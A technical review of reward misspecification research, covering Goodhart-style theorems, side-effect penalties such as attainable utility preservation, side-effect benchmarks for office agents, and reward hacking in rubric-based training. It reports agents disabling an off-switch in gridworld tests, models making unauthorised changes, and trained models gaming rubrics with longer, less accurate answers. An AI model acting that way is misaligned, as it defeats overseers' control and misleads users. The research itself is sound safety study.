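Both theorems are about optimisation that continues indefinitely, and neither establishes how soon the harm begins. In the content example, a system that stopped when the proxy reached 10 would produce the best possible outcome.

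*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law. The system it studies maximises a proxy but pays a penalty for moving away from a baseline, which is the best behaviour available without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. However little information about those wishes the proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy combined with some strength of optimisation will beat the baseline on average. The result mainly requires that several behaviours tie for best in advance but may differ in practice. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right strength, and measuring A and B alone would not reveal that 10 was the place to stop.

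*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more usable guarantee for a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a baseline policy. The gain in true reward is at least the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the baseline. A system that maximises this lower bound avoids reward hacking. In some cases, though, the bound can't rise above zero, so maximising it may bring no improvement over the baseline.

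Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much information a proxy needs for a highly capable system to optimise it safely without a limit. The minimum number of bits is d/p, where

d = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here a is the lowest acceptable average reward, b is roughly the average reward from optimising an arbitrary goal, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. They argue that the total is prohibitive because describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would need to describe millions or billions of alternatives in case the first choices could not be achieved.

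The formula's result depends heavily on its inputs. If a is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, which is less data than most digital photographs contain. Marklund and colleagues' figure requires good outcomes to be vastly rarer than that, and they don't measure how rare good outcomes are. The basic version of the theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but they argue that this would not help much.

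Other researchers define error as the difference between the proxy score and the true goal, so anything the proxy omits counts as error. A very high score can come from a very good outcome or a very large error, so the effect of optimisation depends on which is more common at the extremes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that heavy optimisation can become useless or harmful depending on how often extreme errors occur. In the cases that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines, optimisation stays useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a case in which the goal reaches its maximum even as the proxy becomes less and less informative.

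These results give some reason for optimism about some incomplete rewards, but a designer rarely knows how the errors behave for extreme outputs, because ordinary testing produces few of them.

### A complete list with the wrong weights

Adding the missing attributes to the reward solves the problem only if their weights are reasonable. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that include every attribute but value the trade-offs differently from the way people do.

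| Proxy | Final state (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| A + B | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| 10A + 10B + C + D | (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) | 15.5 |
| 2A + 2B + C + D | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 19.0 |
| A + B + C + D | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

The weights on diversity and well-being do not need to be exact, because giving them half their proper relative weight recovers most of the possible gain. Giving them only a tenth still leaves the service worse than at the start.

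Cross and colleagues prove that the worst result such a proxy can produce is the worst state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For the content service, that is a state such as (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. In their own example, a restaurant's AI agent weighs both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but some weightings lead it to give up satisfaction entirely. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them.

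A proxy can match people's values almost everywhere and still fail. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. If a proxy assigns the other three the same values people do but gives the crash the highest value, a strong optimiser will choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a random test would almost never include the one that the proxy gets wrong.

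### Two remedies and what they need

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy, letting the system refer to the full state of the world so that it can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy scores the listed attributes the way people would value them with the others held fixed, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

In the content example, this safeguard prevents the system from doing any good as well as any harm. With C and D fixed at 7, their squares use 98 of the 100 units, and A = B = 1 is already the best use of the remaining 2. The system must also protect attributes that nobody has listed, so practical versions penalise changes to the surroundings in general.

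The other remedy keeps the proxy incomplete but has a person review it regularly, and either replace it or switch the system off. This is not enough by itself, because a system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the next review. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch it off immediately. To guarantee an improvement, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need further conditions:

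- The system is efficient, which means that it cuts an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise the proxy.
- The proxy lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on them, and values them as people do.
- The system changes the world slowly enough for the person to revise the proxy before those sensitivities change too much.
- The system doesn't interfere with the person's ability to revise the proxy.

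In the content example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D, so A + B is the right proxy at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop the system. Someone who checked utility only at the start and when the proxy reached 14 would find 16 both times and miss the rise and fall in between.

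Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. At each review, the person lists only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it could trade C for A to reach (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18, and then trade D for B to reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure approaches the best possible state, assuming compactness, diminishing or constant returns, and costs that don't fall as an attribute grows.

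Neth's main objection is that the person would have to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those left out because they were hard to measure, and anyone who knew that much would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests a more modest procedure, in which people optimise the best proxy they have, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop when they get worse. People then need only judge the direction of change, but the procedure no longer guarantees the best outcome or even an improvement.

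For an AI system in training, reviewers could make that judgement by rating whole outputs at intervals, without seeing the proxy score. They might still stop training too late if the harm takes time to appear, as a decline in a community's well-being probably would. They could also blame the system for a decline that had another cause.

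## Deciding what a reward implies about effects it does not mention

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding everything the reward omits at its starting value, which requires a rule for changes that nobody thought to list. Such changes are side effects, meaning changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its reward function does not mention.

Listing side effects one by one is infeasible in most settings. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares the difficulty to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons about actions has to work out what each action leaves unchanged. Painting a door doesn't move it, lock it or change the colour of the ceiling, and nobody could write down every such fact. Similarly, a designer who wants an agent to leave most things alone would have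 to list every effect to penalise. If a room holds 50 objects and a robot could move, break or dirty each of them, the designer has 150 penalties to set. A single penalty for moving a vase would also be the same whether the vase ended up on a shelf or in front of the fire exit.

### Three defaults for an unlisted effect

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test of this problem. An agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point per step. A box blocks the way, and the agent pushes it one cell by walking into it. On the quickest route, say five steps, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, say seven steps, the agent pushes the box to the right and could push it back later. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and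 10 if it ends up in a corner.

| Route | Reward the agent receives | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box to the right | 43 | 43 |

An agent that maximises the reward chooses the corner because it saves two steps. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms in their environments. Both did well on the visible rewards but badly on the hidden scores wherever the two measures differed.

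A designer can choose among three defaults for effects like this one.

| Default | Value of an unlisted effect | Likely result for the box |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Zero | The agent pushes it into the corner |
| Preference for the existing state | Negative for any change | The agent pushes it right, or won't move it at all |
| Uncertainty about what the designer wanted | Unknown | The agent avoids the corner if it plans cautiously, or asks |

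An ordinary reward function is indifferent by default to effects it does not mention. Another option is to assume that people prefer the existing state. This makes sense if they have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, but it also protects arrangements that nobody wants. A third option, the open-world reading, is to treat the value of unmentioned effects as unknown, which requires a further rule for how to act under that uncertainty.

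### The reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate this uncertainty. In its example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and tests it on both. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered. Her code assigns lava a value, perhaps zero, that she didn't choose. Inverse reward design therefore treats the reward as evidence of the behaviour she wanted in the training environment, but not as evidence about anything absent from that environment, such as lava.

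The method describes each route by its features, φ, such as the number of steps and grass cells, and values the route at w·φ, where w is a list of weights. For each reward the designer might have written, let φ̃ be the average features of the routes that reward produces in training. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there. After seeing the actual reward, the probability that w holds the true weights is

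P(w | reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the reward, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the rewards the designer could have written.

For example, suppose β is 1 and each step has a reward of −1. The designer chose a reward that penalises grass, which produces an eight-step route with no grass. She could instead have written one that ignores grass, which produces a six-step route across three grass cells.

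1. If each grass cell truly costs 2, the routes are worth −8 and −12. The model gives her a 98% chance of writing the penalty.
2. If grass truly costs nothing, the routes are worth −8 and −6, and the chance is 12%.
3. Starting from even odds, the probability that grass costs 2 rises to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%.
4. Neither route touches lava, so the weight of lava drops out of the calculation. Its probabilities stay exactly where they started.

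A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava may still cross it. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises average reward will cross it to save a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning. They drew a sample of weights from the calculated probabilities and chose the route with the best worst-case value. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route.

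They tested the method on random maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and each test map was 5% lava. In the easier version, the robot could recognise lava but had no evidence about its weight in the reward, and it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 measurements for each cell, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The robot still avoided lava far more often than one that took the reward literally. Both robots did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains and then based the reward on its labels, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

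The method still assumes that several lists are complete. The features or measurements must distinguish lava from safe ground. The set of possible rewards must include something close to the true one, which may fail if, for instance, the robot sees terrain only as mixtures of red, green and blue. The designer's training environment must also contain only effects that she would have noticed and corrected. If she had developed the reward in the same room as the box gridworld, the agent would have pushed the box into the corner, and the calculation would count this as evidence that she didn't mind. If she had developed it in an empty room, the box would be as unfamiliar as lava, and a cautious agent might refuse to touch it even though it blocks the way.

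Caution about everything unfamiliar also blocks useful discoveries. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it would avoid lava. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer in such cases, but they did not test this.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, raise a different objection. Suppose one switch leads to a safe outcome and another to an unsafe one, and the designer confuses them. They prove that in some such cases no single reward can both look right to the designer and produce the right behaviour. Their example seems to work only if the reward is for pressing a switch, since a reward for reaching the safe outcome would be correct whichever switch led there. But they are right that inverse reward design allows for a designer who forgot about lava but not for one who misunderstands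 how the training environment works.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Other researchers tried to avoid modelling the designer. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes penalising an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this into attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises it whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. If breaking a vase interferes with many arbitrary goals, it probably also interferes with what the designer actually wanted.

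Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The sums run over the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the formula to the box example, using three goals with invented values and a λ of 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments.

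| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push into the corner | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the box to its first position | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Place the box by the right-hand wall | 0.80 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Reach the top-left cell | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Total change | 0 | 1.70 | 0.10 |
| Deduction from the reward | 0 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

None of the three goals mentions corners. The push into the corner costs more because it makes two goals impossible at once.

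Turner and colleagues tested AUP on a version of the box gridworld in which reaching the goal earned 1 point. An ordinary agent pushed the box into the corner, while AUP agents took the longer route. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce this behaviour. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for that step was therefore 1, and multiplying it by λ, which sets the penalty's strength, left a net reward of 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished the task. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

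The AUP penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent facing shutdown could pursue more goals if it disabled its off-switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that. In the tests, agents with a losses-only penalty disabled the switch. The simplest version of AUP also disabled it, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead and missed a shutdown due two steps later.

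In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow or die according to their neighbours. Agents earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and side effects were damage to green patterns that the reward ignored. With a single auxiliary goal learned from random exploration, AUP reduced side effects to 28% of an ordinary agent's level on the easiest task and 39% on the most chaotic one, without losing reward. It reduced them to about 75% on another task and to 63% on a fourth, where it earned less reward. When the penalty was large enough, the agent did not move at all.

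AUP replaces the list of side effects with a list of goals, and it does not penalize an effect that leaves the agent's ability to achieve those goals unchanged. Random goals apparently protected the box and many of the green patterns because damaging them affects the agent's ability to achieve so many goals. A leaked secret is harder to penalize this way because the leak may not change what the agent can do. AUP also assumes that doing nothing is an acceptable baseline.

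### What to compare the outcome with

Every penalty for change needs a baseline, the state of the world against which the designer measures the change. Researchers have tried three.

| Baseline | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The starting state | A pallet is moving towards a worker who needs it. The agent blocks it, because its arrival would change the room |
| The state that would exist if the agent had never acted | The agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be destroyed |
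| The state that would follow if the agent stopped acting now | The agent opens a door to go out, and the wind knocks over a vase. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the expected outcome, so the agent has no reason to close it |

Turner and colleagues saw the pallet and conveyor-belt failures in gridworld tests and chose to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. They simulated several steps ahead to catch delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues use the door to show why this can fail. The agent gets the same penalty for opening the door whether or not it closes it afterwards. They recommend comparing the outcome of its actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

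However, that baseline also led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases, the agent restores the outcome that would have occurred if it had not acted. Closing the door is good because it prevents a side effect of the task, but returning the vase undoes the task itself. A baseline alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the designer has to specify which changes are part of the goal.

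SafeLife offers some evidence of how much the choice matters. A simple penalty for any difference from the starting state protected green patterns better than AUP did on two tasks where little moved by itself. On the chaotic task, where the surroundings changed constantly, an agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

### Tasks that require an irreversible step

Rewarding an agent for being able to return to the starting state does not protect its surroundings when the task itself rules out a return. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the agent loses the whole reward for reversibility when it breaks the first one. It then loses no further reward if it sets fire to the kitchen.

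The box gridworld has the same flaw, though it is less obvious. The agent can push the box right and later push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box and can't return to the exact starting state. Pushing the box right therefore loses the reward for reversibility, just as pushing it into the corner does, so the agent takes the shorter route into the corner.

Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method replaces the single goal of returning to the start with many possible goals. At the end of the current task, the agent earns a bonus for how easily it could begin another. Where actions have predictable results, the bonus is

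β × Σ F(i) × γ^Nᵢ

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, Nᵢ is the number of steps it would take, and γ is slightly below 1. An impossible task adds nothing to the bonus. If the box ends up on the right, the agent can still complete tasks that involve moving it, so that route earns the larger bonus. Breaking an egg rules out a few future tasks and a kitchen fire rules out many, so the agent can still lose more of the bonus after the first irreversible step.

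The bonus also rewards the agent for stopping other people from using things up. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person who will eat it. Future tasks involving sushi are possible only if the sushi survives, so the agent takes it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by replacing Nᵢ with the larger of the number of steps needed from the agent's actual state and the number needed from the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. In the second state the sushi is gone, so tasks involving it would take infinitely many steps and the agent earns nothing by saving it. The researchers prove that this removes the incentive to interfere, provided that actions have predictable results.

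The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in the sushi test and side effects per episode in the other tests. In the last column, the agent collects two coins and may trap two boxes on the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
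| Future tasks, with baseline, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory when Krakovna and colleagues added a third coin and box. The approximation worked on that version, but the agent using it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

This method needs a complete list of future tasks. In the experiments, each task was to reach a particular state of the grid, and all tasks were equally likely. The list covers only what the simulation represents, so if the grid doesn't record scratches, the method doesn't penalize scratching the box. Equal probabilities also give a pointless arrangement of boxes the same importance as a useful one. Finally, someone has to supply the baseline. Doing nothing is easy to define in a gridworld, but for a robot carrying a tray or driving a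 car, it could be the most damaging choice.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) connects this approach with uncertainty about what the designer wants. It describes a game in which a person reveals the objective only after the agent has begun to act. Until then, the agent does best by maximising its average performance over the plausible objectives, which tends to mean keeping options open. Uncertainty can thus lead the agent to prefer the existing state, although the agent again needs a list of plausible objectives.

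### Side effects of language-model agents

Language models that operate email, calendars and databases now cause side effects in ordinary office work, but researchers have hardly tried the older methods on them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes closest, adapting AUP's penalty to language-model agents. It replaces AUP's Q-values with scores from other models and assumes that a safe baseline action is always available. There seems to be no published test of inverse reward design or the future-task method on such agents.

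More recent work mostly measures side effects or restricts particular actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark that gives each of its 201 office tasks a list of authorised changes. Apart from minor bookkeeping, any other change counts as a violation, even a helpful one. For example, if the user asks for a reply to a customer's email, the agent must not also comment on a linked support ticket. This closed list is practical because office software offers a limited set of actions and records each one, but a robot in a furnished room has no comparable log.

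The 11 models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included a violation. That figure overstates how often a model completes a clear request and also does something extra, because it includes ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding one of two emails with the same subject. In those tasks, the only correct response is to ask, and the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

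People do not always agree on what a request authorises. Three reviewers looked at a sample of the flagged changes. Most of them reached a clear verdict in 78 cases, and that verdict matched the benchmark's in 72. Other cases produced no majority. If only changes visible to outsiders count, the overall violation rate falls by half, to 7.6%.

Telling agents to seek confirmation reduced violations by 52 to 71% in three models, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Asking is not easy to teach, either. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when the request was ambiguous.

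Evaluators who score agents with rubrics face the frame problem too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a rubric cannot list every way a task might go wrong, such as an agent adding an unrequested item to a shopping cart. It recommends reviewing the agent's actions for such effects in a pass separate from the rubric check.

Researchers have returned to reversibility as a rule for deciding when an agent needs permission. *POLAR* (2026) builds on the earlier reinforcement-learning work by giving each proposed action a graded reversibility score. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 software tools into five classes, from those that only read data to those whose effects nobody can undo. An action missing from their list is treated as irreversible, so the agent must ask first. The classifications are open to dispute. When one of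 the two researchers rated 148 of the tools, largely by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the original list.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to recorded runs, including 29 in which they could identify the action that carried out an attacker's instructions. Their system would have required approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 under a simple rule requiring approval for any change. All 11 extra cases came from treating web requests as possible leaks of private data, so the experiment is better evidence for monitoring disclosures than for grading reversibility.

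*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has taken an irreversible step, no improvement to the model can eliminate the loss from changing course. It proposes redesigning the tools to include an undo function, or moving irreversible steps to the end of the work. A good planner could also postpone such steps without new tools.

An undo function still needs a baseline. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy removed an agent's edit but also erased work that someone else had done afterwards. The file matched its starting state exactly, so a check against that state would have found no damage. A method that merged the versions kept the other person's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and did not proceed when they overlapped.

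## Writing and combining rubric criteria for training

A specification for written answers can leave out qualities of the text, such as whether an answer contains a false aside or buries its most important advice. An answer key cannot list every good reply to a medical question, so developers often train models using rubrics instead.

### From criteria to a single number

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual method. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, another language model acts as the judge and decides whether each new answer meets each criterion. A formula then turns these verdicts into one reward, most often a weighted sum:

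reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and the denominator sums only the positive weights.

Suppose someone writes that their chest has hurt for an hour and asks what to do. The table shows two answers scored with an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
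|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Advises against driving | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that signal an emergency | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Names possible causes | 4 | No | Yes |
| Describes the tests a doctor may run | 4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a follow-up visit | 4 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 18/30 = 0.60 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

The long answer leaves out the ambulance instruction, the only one that matters, but still scores higher, so training would make answers like it more common. Any weight above 12 for that instruction would put the short answer ahead, but many rubrics have around 30 criteria, which give a model far more ways to make up lost points.

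The rubric is also missing criteria. If the long answer also gave a false cause or ran to ten pages, its reward would stay at 0.67, because no criterion covers either fault. Researchers disagree about whether adding up the criteria or leaving some out does more harm.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

A reward can also rise because the judge makes mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these mistakes from gaps in the rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any disagreement with the training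 judge came from the marking.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judges gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for a point that the answer merely implied, or for a related point instead of the required one.

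In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) isolated judge error by adding known biases to a judge. They tested the resulting models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A model trained with a bonus for praising its own answers scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus.

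To look for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the same model before rubric training, using their answers to 500 questions. Three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The judges also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

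| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The judges without a rubric still had a list, since their instructions included the first five qualities in the table and emphasized factual correctness. The experiment therefore compares two specifications. Someone who wanted the fullest possible answer might prefer the rubric, but few people would accept the loss of factual correctness in medical advice.

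### Things to include and things to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics list. They classified the 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions as presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, or absence criteria, which require it to avoid something. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the total weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Criteria that required a specific factual statement made up 49.4% of the total weight.

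With training, the weighted share of presence criteria (the larger group) that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can often meet these with one stock sentence. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Absence criteria are harder to list than presence criteria. A rubric writer can read one good answer and write down what it contains, but a list of faults has to anticipate all the bad answers, including kinds that the model will produce only after training begins to reward them. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many faults, but the judge has to check every claim in the answer to apply it, whereas it can confirm a presence criterion by finding a single passage.

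This explanation rests on correlations. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false did not rise with the number of criteria met, so these answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setting once and did not test whether training on a rubric with more absence criteria would reduce the problem.

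### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes this diagnosis and attributes the problem to the weighted sum. The paper reports on Qwen3-4B, another small model, which was trained on medical rubrics and scored on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged both, agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another.

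Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was to avoid an overly verbose emergency referral.

The researchers then kept the same criteria but changed how the scores were combined. An answer earns the combined weight of a conjunctive group only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the first three criteria in the chest-pain rubric form one group, worth 18, and the last three form another, worth 12. The short answer completes the first group and earns 18/30, or 0.60. The long answer completes only the second and earns 12/30, or 0.40, so the ranking of the two answers reverses.

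Grouping also changes how much reward the model gains from each improvement. Suppose the model always advises against driving but recommends an ambulance in only 5% of its answers. Under the weighted sum, learning to list emergency symptoms every time adds 4/30, or 0.13, to its average reward. Under grouping, it adds only 18/30 × 0.05, or 0.03, because the 95% of answers that don't recommend an ambulance still fail the group. Once the model always lists the symptoms, learning to recommend the ambulance every time adds 0.32 under the weighted sum and 0.57 under grouping.

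The full method, ProRubric, has a language model rewrite each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, which names a condition under which the group earns nothing, whatever else the answer contains. For chest pain, the condition might be that the answer delays urgent care. An ordinary 3-point penalty, by contrast, can be outweighed by meeting one more 4-point criterion.

The table gives averages over three training runs for each reward.

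| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same wording, in conjunctive groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same wording, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

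Grouping the original wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Shorter answers and heavier weights on the critical criteria recovered almost none. Removing the failure clauses from the full method lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, about as much as it varied between runs.

Even the best result in the table is 17 points below the untrained model. One reason is that the method still adds the group scores together. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer that fails the first group, which covers the need for urgent care, but completes the other three still earns 174/233, or 75% of the maximum. Putting every criterion into one group would prevent this, but when this was tried, about two-thirds of the sets of attempts received identical rewards, so training had nothing to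 learn from those sets.

A penalty for moving away from the untrained model helped the grouped reward more than the weighted sum. At one moderate setting, the grouped reward reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. The grouped reward kept nearly half its gain in coverage at that setting and lost only 6 points of appropriateness. Fine-tuning the model on example answers, without a reward, did better on both measures (66.3 and about 35) but lowered the model's scores on separate medical and science exams.

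The pattern did not hold everywhere. The researchers also used the same four general criteria to score models trained in four subjects. These criteria included whether an answer addresses the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material.

| Subject | Change after training with a weighted sum | Change after training with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
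| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved under both rewards, and the researchers do not know why. In science, grouping the criteria in their original wording or rewriting them one at a time recovered at most about 3 points, while ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9). Requiring a response to meet every criterion in a group suits questions about medical emergencies better than surveys of research methods.

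### Comparing the two explanations

The best evidence for missing criteria comes from an extra experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which added one criterion to every medical rubric. The criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

| Appropriateness after training | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
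| Groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 43.1 |

With a weighted sum, the added criterion recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as regrouping the original wording, and coverage did not fall. The researchers leave it out of their method because it requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason not to count it as a general improvement, but adding an important criterion that a rubric lacks should help most on a test of the quality it describes, as it did here.

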